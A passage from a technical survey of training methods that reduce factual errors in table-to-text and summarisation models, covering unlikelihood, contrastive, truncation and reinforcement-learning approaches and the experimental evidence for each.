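Human raters also counted the supported and contradicted facts in 20 sentences for each of 20 games. The basic model averaged 1.65 supported and 2.31 contradicted facts per sentence. Adding both extra terms changed these averages to 2.43 and 1.16, and both differences were statistically significant. The model with the better copy mechanism averaged 3.05 and 1.48. Contradictions fell from 58% of all counted facts to 32% with the extra terms and 33% with the better copy mechanism, so the raters found the two about equally accurate. The raters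 also marked 26% of the facts in the human-written reports as contradicted, which suggests that some of the contradictions they marked were their own mistakes.

According to *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020), only about 60% of the content of RotoWire's reports can be traced to the records. Wang built a cleaned version of the dataset with 50% more data, and also improved fidelity by training a model to reconstruct the table. Reconstruction leaves the ordinary loss in place, however, so the model is still trained to imitate the references.

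Side tasks can train the encoder as well as the decoder. *Hierarchical Encoder with Auxiliary Supervision for Neural Table-to-Text Generation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) trained its table encoder on three side tasks: labelling the items in a sequence, reproducing a text from its own encoding, and assigning several labels at once. The model achieved the best results of its time on WikiBio in both automatic and human evaluation. Because it also had a new two-level encoder, those results don't isolate the effect of the side tasks.

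### Learning from wrong sentences

Maximum-likelihood training treats every text in the dataset as a good one. Unlikelihood training adds texts that are known to be wrong, called negative samples, and lowers their probability. For a negative sample y′, the loss is

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t} \log\big(1 - p(y'_t \mid y'_1, \dots, y'_{t-1}, x)\big)$$

In this form, the loss penalises every word, including the correct ones. In the negative sample "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead", a probability of 0.99 for "Dahlquist" after "Michael" would add 4.6 to the loss. A probability of 0.1 for "California", the word that most needs correcting, would add only 0.1, one of the smallest penalties in the sentence.

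Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *R2D2*, avoided this problem by penalising only the words they had changed. Their negative samples are references with one name replaced, either by another name from the same column of the table or by a name that the model itself produced when asked to continue the sentence. The changed words get the unlikelihood loss and the rest get the ordinary one. The network also has a detection task, which is to judge whether each word (or, in another version, the whole sentence) is original:

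$$L_{\text{RD}} = -\sum_{t} \big[\, l_t \log q_t + (1 - l_t) \log(1 - q_t) \,\big]$$

l_t is 1 for an original word and 0 for a replaced one, and q_t is the network's probability that the word is original. A weight λ divides the total between writing and detection. Nan and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.5 worked best.

The experiments used T5-base, a pretrained language model small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. The three datasets cover different tasks: answering questions about a table (FeTaQA), writing statements that follow from a table (LogicNLG), and describing highlighted cells (ToTTo). The table below compares ordinary fine-tuning with the proposed method. The entailment score is the percentage of outputs that an entailment classifier accepts. Three people also rated 200 outputs per dataset.

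| Dataset | Entailment score | BLEU | Rated faithful | Rated as covering the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FeTaQA | 74.8 → 77.9 | 30.5 → 31.5 | 61.3% → 68.7% | 54.8% → 61.8% |
| LogicNLG | 84.1 → 85.6 | 18.2 → 18.5 | 40.7% → 41.2% | 69.0% → 66.5% |
| ToTTo | 90.3 → 91.3 | 48.7 → 49.2 | 81.0% → 83.2% | 81.2% → 84.7% |

On FeTaQA, fidelity and coverage both improved by seven points, which is unusual among these experiments. On LogicNLG, the share of names found in neither the table nor the reference fell from 11.4% to 5.8%, but the raters saw almost no improvement in fidelity. The model was apparently making false statements about the right names. Nan and colleagues suspect that many of their negative samples for this dataset were true. In their example table of Assyrian kings, Sargon I reigned for 39 years and Naram-Sin for 44. If the reference were "Sargon I reigned for over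 30 years", replacing Sargon I with Naram-Sin would produce another true sentence, which training would penalise.

The detection task seems to have contributed little. Of the 35 versions of the method that Nan and colleagues report on FeTaQA, eight had lower entailment scores than ordinary fine-tuning, and seven of those eight used detection without unlikelihood. The average score was 75.2 with detection alone, 76.6 with unlikelihood alone and 76.8 with both, compared with 74.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. The best version with unlikelihood alone scored 77.9, the same as the version in the table. These differences are weak evidence, though, because the classifier missed 36% of the sentences that the researchers had deliberately made false.

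Contrastive learning uses negative samples differently. Instead of lowering the probability of particular words, it pushes the network's internal representations of right and wrong texts apart. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, applied it to news summaries. They made a second correct summary for each article by translating the reference into German and back. For a pair of correct summaries i and j, the loss is

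$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_k)/\tau)}$$

h is a summary's representation, which is the average of the decoder's outputs over all its words after one more small network has transformed it. The function sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant set to 1, and k runs over all the article's other summaries, right and wrong. Suppose that there are three wrong summaries and that all the similarities are 0.9. The fraction is then 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If training lowers the similarity to the wrong summaries to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.85. Cao and Wang added this loss to the ordinary one with a weight of 1 in every experiment.

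After checking 600 summaries by hand, they noticed that models tend to give a low probability to the start of a name or number that is wrong and unsupported by the article. One model gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, but 0.92 to "Wayne" in "Wayne Rooney", which was correct although it was also missing from the article. They therefore used the model's own summaries as negative samples if the summaries contained a name or number to which the model had given a low probability. They also made negative samples by editing references, as Nan and colleagues later did.

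The main automatic measure was QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether the answers to each text's questions can be found in the other. With the pretrained model BART, contrastive training beat unlikelihood training on the same negative samples in 12 of 14 comparisons. The gains over ordinary training were small. On XSum, contrastive training with low-confidence samples raised QuestEval from 33.09 to 33.35 but lowered ROUGE-L from 37.1 to 36.2. Unlikelihood training on those samples was much more harmful, lowering QuestEval to 32.01 and ROUGE-L to 32.0. It penalised every word in the samples, although most of the words were probably correct.

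Three people then compared summaries of 100 articles per dataset with those from ordinary training. Summaries in the second dataset, CNN/DailyMail, copy more of the article. Each cell below gives the percentage of summaries rated better, then the percentage rated worse. The rest were ties.

| Training | XSum, fidelity | XSum, informativeness | CNN/DailyMail, fidelity | CNN/DailyMail, informativeness |
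| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikelihood, references with invented names | 26.3 / 11.7 | 6.3 / 13.0 | 17.3 / 3.0 | 18.0 / 11.0 |
| Contrastive, summaries of other articles | 21.7 / 10.3 | 5.3 / 14.7 | 20.7 / 2.3 | 17.3 / 8.0 |
| Contrastive, low-confidence summaries | 31.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 13.0 | 20.0 / 2.3 | 15.7 / 8.7 |

All three methods improved fidelity on both datasets. They also improved informativeness on CNN/DailyMail, but on XSum, where unsupported references are most common, each made summaries less informative more often than more informative.

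The ratings don't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because the unlikelihood model was trained with different negative samples. On XSum, contrastive training was the best of the three methods for fidelity when its negative samples were low-confidence summaries, but had the smallest net gain when they were summaries of other articles, so the choice of samples may matter as much as the choice of loss. The contrastive models more often replaced a wrong name or number with the right one, while the unlikelihood model more often deleted it. Deleting an error also makes a summary more faithful, but leaves it less informative than correcting the error would.

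### Ignoring suspect training text

All of the losses so far work against the maximum-likelihood loss, which continues to reward the model for predicting "Silkworm". A simpler remedy is to stop rewarding it. Kang and Hashimoto, who found that headlines with unsupported facts have higher losses than supported ones, turned this into a training method called loss truncation. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data in the ordinary way.
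2. Keep a histogram of the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and use it to estimate the cutoff above which a fraction c of the losses lie.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of any example above the cutoff to zero.

The first step is needed because an untrained model's losses can't be used to identify bad examples. This step also provides much of the fluency, since the model can learn good English even from a headline with an invented day.

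The loss is an imperfect guide to which headlines are unsupported. Over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed an invented fact, but Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 for the Gigaword headlines, which meant dropping about 60% of the examples. By their own count, only 35% needed a fact missing from the article, so they must also have dropped many supported headlines, presumably the less predictable ones.

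They also proved a guarantee for the method. It concerns total variation distance, which is 0 if the model's texts are indistinguishable from the references and 1 if a perfect judge could always tell them apart:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\theta, p_{\text{ref}})^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_\theta) + 2c + c^2$$

p_t is the distribution of the references that remain. The bound is useful if c is small, because a few impossible references no longer make the right-hand side infinite. But when c is 0.6, the last two terms alone add up to 1.56, and the left-hand side can never exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore empty for the model they tested, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

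Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the references. The gain can't be credited to the training alone, because the truncated model also generated many headlines for each article and chose one at random from the most probable tenth. This selection cut the model's diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. More copying could also explain part of the gain, and later comparisons that hold copying constant can test this.

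Truncation discards whole examples. The drummer's reference would go because of one band name, and "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer" would go with it. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, considered this impractical for WikiBio, where most references contain something unsupported. They skip individual words instead, using a confidence score for each one:

$$C_t = A_t + (1 - A_t)\, P_B(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

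A_t measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the decoder relies on the table when it produces word t. P_B is the word's probability under a separate language model that has no access to the table and learns only stock phrasing. A word gets a high score if it comes from the table or is one that any biography would have at that point. Tian and colleagues observed A_t values between 0.6 and 0.9 for words that the table supports, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for stock words and hallucinations. If A_t is 0.3 for both "was" and "Silkworm", "was" scores 0.93 with a P_B of 0.9, while "Silkworm" scores 0.31 with a P_B of 0.01.

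During training, a program randomly keeps or skips each word of the reference, with the odds of keeping it proportional to C^ρ. The learned exponent ρ reached about 3.4 on WikiBio, which makes the odds of keeping "was" over 40 times those of keeping "Silkworm". The generator then learns to produce only the kept words. Skipping every word would be the easiest way to reduce this loss, so the objective includes another term that penalises near-certain keep-or-skip decisions.

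In one example, the table gives Frank Lino's name, birth date and birthplace, and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". Lino was a member of the Bonanno crime family. The ordinary model described him as "an American criminal defense attorney". The new model ended its sentence at "is an American", which is faithful but not very useful.

The averages follow the same pattern as that example. With the same underlying network, PARENT precision rose from 77.6 to 79.5, but recall fell from 42.1 to 40.6, BLEU fell from 41.1 to 38.1, and the average output shrank from 19.1 words to 17.0. Skipping words in training caused these declines. When Tian and colleagues trained the model normally and used the confidence score only to adjust word probabilities during generation, precision, recall and BLEU all rose slightly from the original scores, to 78.3, 42.4 and 41.3.

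People also rated 500 outputs from each of several versions. The versions below use either an older recurrent network or one with a pretrained encoder. Some delete any word whose confidence score is below a threshold, and one of these also has a setting that favours longer texts.

| Version | Faithful | Table cells covered | Fluent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network, ordinary training | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% |
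| Recurrent network, confidence training | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% |
| Pretrained encoder, ordinary training | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% |
| Pretrained encoder, confidence training, threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% |
| Pretrained encoder, confidence training, threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% |
| Pretrained encoder, confidence training, threshold 0.8, longer texts | 80.8% | 40.2% | 85.4% |

Raters counted a statement as faithful if either the table or the reference supported it, so they would have accepted "Silkworm". The first column therefore overstates fidelity in the sense used here. Tian and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in faithfulness only for the recurrent network.

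The last three rows are the closest these experiments come to a measured Pareto frontier. A threshold of 0.5 slightly improved all three ratings compared with ordinary training. Raising it to 0.8 made another 5.4% of the sentences faithful but 7.4% fewer of them fluent, because deleting words leaves gaps in the grammar. Favouring longer texts then recovered some coverage but lost most of the extra fidelity. The other experiments with human ratings tested each loss at a single weight, so they don't show how much fluency or coverage would be lost by increasing fidelity further.

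## Reinforcement learning with rewards for word overlap and question answering

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a differentiable reward, so researchers could use it to train models directly on the scores they already used for evaluation. They began with ROUGE and BLEU, which are easy to calculate but poor measures of fidelity.

### Self-critical training and the mixed loss

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. They used self-critical training, a version of REINFORCE that Rennie and colleagues had developed for image captions. For each article, the model writes two summaries. In the first, yˢ, it draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities. In the second, ŷ, it takes the most probable word at every step (greedy decoding). The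 loss is

$$L_{\text{rl}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

The reward of the greedy summary is the baseline. Training makes the words of the sampled summary more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below. Each article has its own baseline, so an easy article doesn't cause large updates just because every summary of it scores well.

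Suppose the greedy output for the drummer's table is "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle Washington" and the sampled output is the false Grateful Dead sentence. Their ROUGE-L F-scores against the reference are 0.67 and 0.76. Because the sampled output scores higher, this step would make every word of the false sentence more probable, including "Grateful" and "Dead".

ROUGE can also rise while the writing gets worse. When Paulus and colleagues trained on the reward alone, one summary of a motor-racing article ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races", followed by stray words and full stops. Its ROUGE-1 was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the summary from ordinary training. They therefore mixed the two losses:

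$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ml}}$$

L_ml is the maximum-likelihood loss, and they set γ to 0.9984. That gives the reinforcement loss 624 times the weight of the other, although the real imbalance is smaller, because L_rl includes a reward difference that is often close to zero. Five crowd workers rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
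| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The mixed loss kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and produced the most readable summaries. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward made summaries almost always run to the maximum length and often stop mid-sentence.

Nobody rated the model outputs for fidelity. In the motor-racing example, the mixed model wrote that Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", but in the article, the team-mates are Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, and the 11 races were not all in Bahrain.

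The likelihood term works much like a KL penalty, but it pulls the model towards the references instead of the starting model. This protects fluency, but it also means the loss still favours "Silkworm". *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) kept the likelihood term in one version and replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, which compares word vectors and so gives credit for paraphrases. BERTScore still compares the output only with the reference.

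### PARENT as the reward

Rebuffel and colleagues used the same mixed loss and self-critical training, with PARENT as the reward. PARENT takes the table into account, so it reverses the update in the drummer example and makes the false sentence less probable. In the version they used for training, the single-word scores are 0.93 for the Seattle sentence and 0.74 for the Grateful Dead sentence.

They first tried γ = 0.9987. PARENT rose substantially, but fluency dropped sharply and BLEU was less than half that of earlier models. They settled on γ = 0.9, which lowers the ratio of the two weights from 768 to 9. These were preliminary trials, and the paper gives no results for values in between, so it is unclear at what value of γ fluency and BLEU begin to fall.

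The experiments used two datasets. WikiBio has the unreliable references described earlier. WebNLG has 35,970 small sets of facts, and people wrote its references specifically to express every fact. Rebuffel and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a Transformer, both with copy mechanisms, and then continued training each with the mixed loss:

| Dataset and model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT F1 |
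| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiBio, recurrent | 42.80 → 44.17 | 78.70 → 80.01 | 45.16 → 46.60 | 55.10 → 56.72 |
| WikiBio, Transformer | 41.09 → 42.40 | 80.02 → 80.37 | 44.31 → 45.83 | 54.74 → 56.15 |
| WebNLG, recurrent | 54.9 → 63.20 | 73.15 → 74.51 | 69.91 → 70.68 | 69.67 → 71.27 |
| WebNLG, Transformer | 53.45 → 57.07 | 75.17 → 75.06 | 64.15 → 66.70 | 67.38 → 69.01 |

Recall and F1 rose significantly in all four rows. PARENT precision, which unsupported text lowers, rose significantly only for the recurrent network on WikiBio. The automatic scores are therefore better evidence of fewer omissions than of fewer hallucinations.

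Still, the PARENT reward improved precision without the usual loss of coverage. On WikiBio, it raised the recurrent network's PARENT precision by 1.3 points and recall by 1.4, whereas the confidence training of Tian and colleagues had raised precision but lowered recall. The average output length rose slightly, from 19.2 to 19.8 words.

It's unsurprising that training on PARENT raises PARENT. BLEU was not part of the reward, but its rise isn't fully independent evidence, since PARENT also gives credit for matching the wording of the reference. Human ratings are a better test, and Rebuffel and colleagues collected them for 100 WikiBio tables:

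| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent | Factual | Table rows expressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| References | 91.7% | 32.1% | 4.25 |
| Earlier system | 84.5% | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| Recurrent network with PARENT reward | 94% | 72.6% | 4.22 |

The earlier system also used reinforcement learning, but its reward combined BLEU and a measure of word importance, and its attention mechanism was designed to cover the whole table.

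The raters never saw output from the same network trained without the PARENT reward, so their ratings don't show how much of the gap between the network's 72.6% and the references' 32.1% came from that reward. Much of the gap may have existed before reinforcement learning began, because Dhingra and colleagues found that even ordinary training can produce sentences that people rate above the WikiBio references. The comparison with the earlier system doesn't isolate the reward's effect either, because the two systems also differ in architecture.

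The reward is also flawed because PARENT's precision gives full credit for any phrase in the reference, even if the table lacks it. Rebuffel and colleagues left PARENT's measure of table coverage out of the training reward, partly because WikiBio's writers are supposed to select from the table and partly to save computation. Under the remaining formula, a word-for-word copy of the reference always gets the maximum reward. "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm" scores 1.00, more than the fully supported Seattle sentence.

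This probably matters less in practice than it seems to. The model has no access to the reference when it generates text, so it would rarely produce "Silkworm", and any other band name would lower its precision. Leaving the band out doesn't reduce recall. The flaw should do more harm when the unsupported detail is easy to predict. If most biographies of people with English names contain "American", a model can increase its reward by including the word whether or not the table gives a nationality.

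PARENT also treats a table as an unordered collection of facts about one subject. Rebuffel and colleagues warn that, for a basketball table, "James Harden scored 20 points" could get a high PARENT score if any player had scored 20. In RotoWire, this kind of error matters most, and a PARENT reward would barely discourage it.

Some of the gain may come from copying. After training with the reward, the network copied 9.9 words from the table instead of 9.3 in its shorter outputs, and 12.1 instead of 11.5 in its longer ones. The average output grew by about the same number of words, so the extra length may be mostly copied text. Copying can be what the reader wants in a table-to-text task, but it differs from learning to describe the facts more accurately in new words.

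### Questions and entailment from the reference

Another way to reward content is to check whether a reader could answer questions from the summary. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, turned each sentence of the human summary into fill-in-the-blank questions by removing a name or another important word. One part of the reward measured how well a network could fill the blanks using only the generated summary. The other parts covered adequacy, fluency and length, with weights tuned on held-out data.

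Their summariser was extractive, so it could only select words and phrases from the article. The reward therefore mainly taught it what to include. For a model that chooses its own words, the same reward could encourage hallucination. For example, a question might be "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the Seattle band ____". The table doesn't contain the answer, so the model could earn the reward only by guessing.

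Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used question-answering data more indirectly. They trained a classifier on passages in which people had marked the answers to questions, and used it to predict which words in a summary were important. Their reward was a version of ROUGE that gave those words more weight. The share of answers to a separate set of fill-in-the-blank questions that appeared in the summaries rose from 59.4% to 64.7%. With an ordinary ROUGE reward, it was 60.7%.

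Their other reward used an entailment classifier. For each sentence of the generated summary, the classifier estimated the probability that it followed from the reference. The reward was the average of these probabilities, multiplied by a correction for length:

$$r_{\text{entail}} = \overline{p}_{\text{entail}} \times \frac{\text{words in generated summary}}{\text{words in reference}}$$

The correction stops very short summaries from getting high rewards. But the formula has no upper limit, so it would double the score of a summary twice as long as the reference. A model could raise its reward more by lengthening a summary than by removing an error.

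Pasunuru and Bansal compared summaries with the reference because the classifier worked less well on whole articles, probably since its training examples were much shorter. They reasoned that if the article supports the reference, it also supports anything that follows from the reference. This reasoning fails when the reference contains claims that the article doesn't support. The reward is also low for true statements that the reference leaves out, so it measures the choice of content as well as fidelity.

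The average entailment score rose modestly, from 27.2% with ordinary training to 28.2% with a ROUGE reward and 29.0% with the entailment reward. The ROUGE reward, which needs no entailment classifier, therefore produced more than half of the improvement. Copying doesn't explain the gain, since the share of four-word sequences not found in the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%.

Pasunuru and Bansal combined rewards by alternating between them from one small batch of examples to the next, so they didn't have to choose explicit weights. But when each step is small, alternating two updates has nearly the same effect as adding them, so the scale of each reward acts as an implicit weight.

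Crowd workers compared 100 summaries from the model trained on the importance and entailment rewards with those of an older published system. They preferred the new model for relevance in 55 cases and the old one in 34, with almost the same figures for readability. Relevance included correctness, which the workers didn't rate separately. They also didn't compare the model with the version from before training on these rewards.

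### Radiology reports

Radiology is a more favourable setting because the important facts form a short list. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to write the summary of a chest X-ray report from the radiologist's detailed findings. "Pneumonia is seen" and "pneumonia is not seen" have high word overlap but opposite meanings. Earlier work in this field had found factual errors in about 30% of machine-written summaries.

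A rule-based program called CheXpert extracts whether a text reports each of a set of observations, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. The factual reward is the share of these on which the generated summary and the radiologist's summary agree:

$$r_C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[v_i = \hat{v}_i]$$

Here vᵢ and v̂ᵢ are the values for observation i in the two summaries. Omitting a condition and inventing one lower the score equally, so a nearly empty text can't get a perfect score if the patient has one of the conditions. But if a patient has two of nine conditions, a summary that mentions neither still scores 7/9. Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem in evaluation and measured an F1 score for each condition instead, but they kept simple agreement as the reward.

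They combined losses for the factual reward and ROUGE-L with the maximum-likelihood loss, and tested the combinations on about 270,000 reports from two hospitals:

| Training | Stanford, ROUGE-L | Stanford, factual F1 | Rhode Island, ROUGE-L | Rhode Island, factual F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| With ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
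| With factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| With both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

At Stanford, the ROUGE reward alone accounts for 7.3 of the 10 points gained with the factual reward, although its only information about medical conditions came from the wording of the reference.

Two board-certified radiologists then compared summaries of 50 Stanford reports. Unlike the raters in the PARENT experiment, they saw summaries from the same network trained with and without reinforcement learning. They judged the version with both rewards more correct and complete in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%. They also preferred it overall, by 48% to 28%, but found it less fluent in 33% of comparisons and more fluent in only 7%.

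Fluency may have fallen partly because the model used fewer stock phrases. The ordinary model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries of the Stanford development reports. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 24%, closer to the radiologists' 17%. One summary from the ordinary model consisted only of that phrase, which was fluent but contradicted the findings, which described worsening fluid in the lungs.

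All of these scores measure agreement with the radiologist's summary rather than with the findings, because CheXpert was less accurate on the findings section. The method also depends on a domain with few possible facts, and Zhang and colleagues said extending it to general text was an unsolved problem. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) replaced the list of conditions with a reward for matching medical entities and relations, and reported further gains. *FactReranker* (2023) argued that such rewards give no factual guidance while the model is generating text, and instead ranked finished candidates by factual consistency.

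### Learning the reward, or only becoming more confident

If a ROUGE reward improves medical accuracy, the improvement may have little to do with what the reward measures. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised this possibility in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English translation model with a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, BLEU rose to 30.72.

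A constant reward contains no information and gives an expected gradient of zero, but training on a finite number of samples can still change the model. Suppose the next word is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. REINFORCE raises A's raw score by 0.1 units if the model samples A and lowers it by 0.9 units if the model samples B. These updates average out to zero, but B appears only about once in ten samples. Translation models rarely sample from exactly the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts A becomes more probable.

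Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's predictions on fewer words, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. In their experiment with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word predictions, which measures how spread out they are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. More concentrated predictions can raise BLEU by making odd word choices less likely, even if the model has learned nothing about translation.

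They also simulated a single next-word choice from a vocabulary of 30,715, using starting probabilities from a real translation model. The correct word received a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words received 1, and the rest received 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the correct word the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed after a million steps. In the real model, about half of the correct words that weren't already ranked first were ranked fourth or lower.

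This would be a serious limitation for fidelity. A model that strongly prefers "California" to "Seattle" would seldom sample "Seattle" and so would seldom be rewarded for it. Sharpening would make "California", the wrong word, even more probable.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test under more varied conditions. They used BLEU rewards from a set of translated talks, starting either from a model already trained on those talks or from one trained on other text:

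| Training | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training compares several sampled translations of the same sentence. On the new kind of text, the constant reward increased the probability of the most likely words more than any informative reward did, but BLEU didn't improve, so this sharpening alone can't explain the gains on that text. The two experiments had conflicting results on whether a constant reward helps, but in both, an informative reward brought only small gains on familiar text. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that the model had little left to learn from familiar text.

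Choshen and colleagues had proved that this form of minimum risk training, the strongest method in the table, doesn't maximise the expected reward, because it rescales the probabilities within each sample. In one of their small examples, the best parameter value is 0.25, but the method converges to about 0.295. A method with this kind of error can still learn more from a few samples than one that converges to the exact optimum in the limit.

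Choshen's group later investigated vocabulary size as a cause. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learning raised BLEU by an average of 1.2 points with a vocabulary of 1,000 word pieces, compared with 0.3 points with the usual 17,000 to 31,000. But the small vocabulary made the starting models so much worse that they still scored lower than the larger-vocabulary models after reinforcement learning.

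They also tried using fixed word vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model, in the output layer, so that learning about one word would carry over to similar words. This scored 1.5 BLEU points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, and two professional translators preferred the results. Most of the gain came from the BERT vectors alone, which added about 1.1 points before reinforcement learning started. Reinforcement learning then added 0.65 points on average, compared with 0.2 without the BERT vectors.

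None of the experiments with PARENT, entailment or radiology rewards included a constant-reward control. With self-critical training, a constant reward would have no effect, because the sampled and greedy outputs would always score the same. That rules out the simplest version of the peakiness explanation, although an informative reward could still sharpen the predictions as a side effect.

The radiology results are better evidence that the content of the reward matters. At both hospitals, the ROUGE reward produced the higher ROUGE score and the factual reward produced the higher factual score. Sharpening alone wouldn't produce that pattern, and it should have made the stock sentence more common, but the sentence became less common. The gain that both rewards share is harder to attribute, because it could come from sharpening, from practice at continuing the model's own text, or from the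 overlap between matching a radiologist's words and matching the diagnosis.

The same dispute has continued with large language models. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as shifting a model towards the responses in which its confidence is already highest, and argues that this can improve performance if higher confidence goes with higher quality. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used mathematics problems to separate the two effects, changing only the training objective. They rewarded responses either for their probability under the original model or for a correct final answer.

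With a 3-billion-parameter model, both rewards worked at first. On one test, the best checkpoint reached 63.5% accuracy with the probability reward and 66.8% with the correctness reward. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 19.6% with the probability reward but was 66.9% with the correctness reward. The drop occurred because short responses tend to have higher total probability, so the model learned to stop early. On harder problems, the correctness reward outperformed every form of sharpening.

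Choshen and colleagues' concern about sampling still applies. In a small simulation with 50 possible choices, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that REINFORCE still favoured whichever choice was most probable at the start. A correct reward can do more than make a model more confident in its existing choices, but only through the outputs that the model samples.

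## Reinforcement learning with an entailment classifier as reward

The rewards described so far all depend at least partly on the reference. An entailment classifier can instead compare the summary with the article, which also allows training on articles that have no reference. Roit and colleagues used this kind of reward. They first fine-tuned T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on XSum with the ordinary loss. Their classifier was another T5-XXL model, trained on general entailment examples rather than on summaries.

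### The reward and one training step

Each word yₙ of a summary y receives the reward

$$r(y_n) = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{NLI}}(y_n) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)}$$

where

$$r_{\text{NLI}}(y_n) = \begin{cases} \log p_{\text{entail}}(x, y) & \text{if } y_n \text{ is the marker that ends the summary} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

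p_entail is the classifier's probability that the summary follows from the article x. The entailment reward comes only at the end because the classifier had learned from complete sentences. The second term, averaged over the model's own outputs, is the KL penalty.

One training step has three parts:

1. The policy writes summaries for 32 articles, drawing each word at random from its predicted probabilities.
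2. The classifier scores each summary against its article, and the frozen starting model calculates how probable it would have found the same words.
3. The program combines the two scores and updates the policy, along with a second network, the value network, which predicts the reward from an unfinished summary.

Suppose the policy writes two summaries of one article. The first contains an unsupported detail, so the classifier scores it 0.2, and the policy is three times as likely to write it as the starting model. The second leaves the detail out and scores 0.9, but the policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model. With α = 0.1, their total rewards are −1.56 and −0.39. With α = 0.2, they are −1.51 and −0.68, so the second summary still has the higher reward, but by a smaller margin.

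The value network helps assign the reward to individual words. If its prediction drops when an invented name appears, the name receives the full penalty for that drop. Earlier words receive a share that shrinks by 5% with each word of distance, and later words receive none. Roit and colleagues trained the value network alone for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, because poor early predictions would have damaged a summariser that already worked. They also found training more stable when they summed the KL penalties and applied the total to the whole summary.

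### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues trained one model with weak regularisation (α = 0.1, sampling temperature 1) and another with strong regularisation (α = 0.2, sampling temperature 0.3). A lower temperature makes a model choose its most probable words more often.

They also tried two ways of using the same classifier without reinforcement learning. Filtering removes every training example whose reference the classifier rejects, which left 60% of XSum. The control-token method keeps all the examples but puts a phrase before each article to mark whether the classifier accepted its reference. After training, the user always supplies the phrase that marks an accepted reference.

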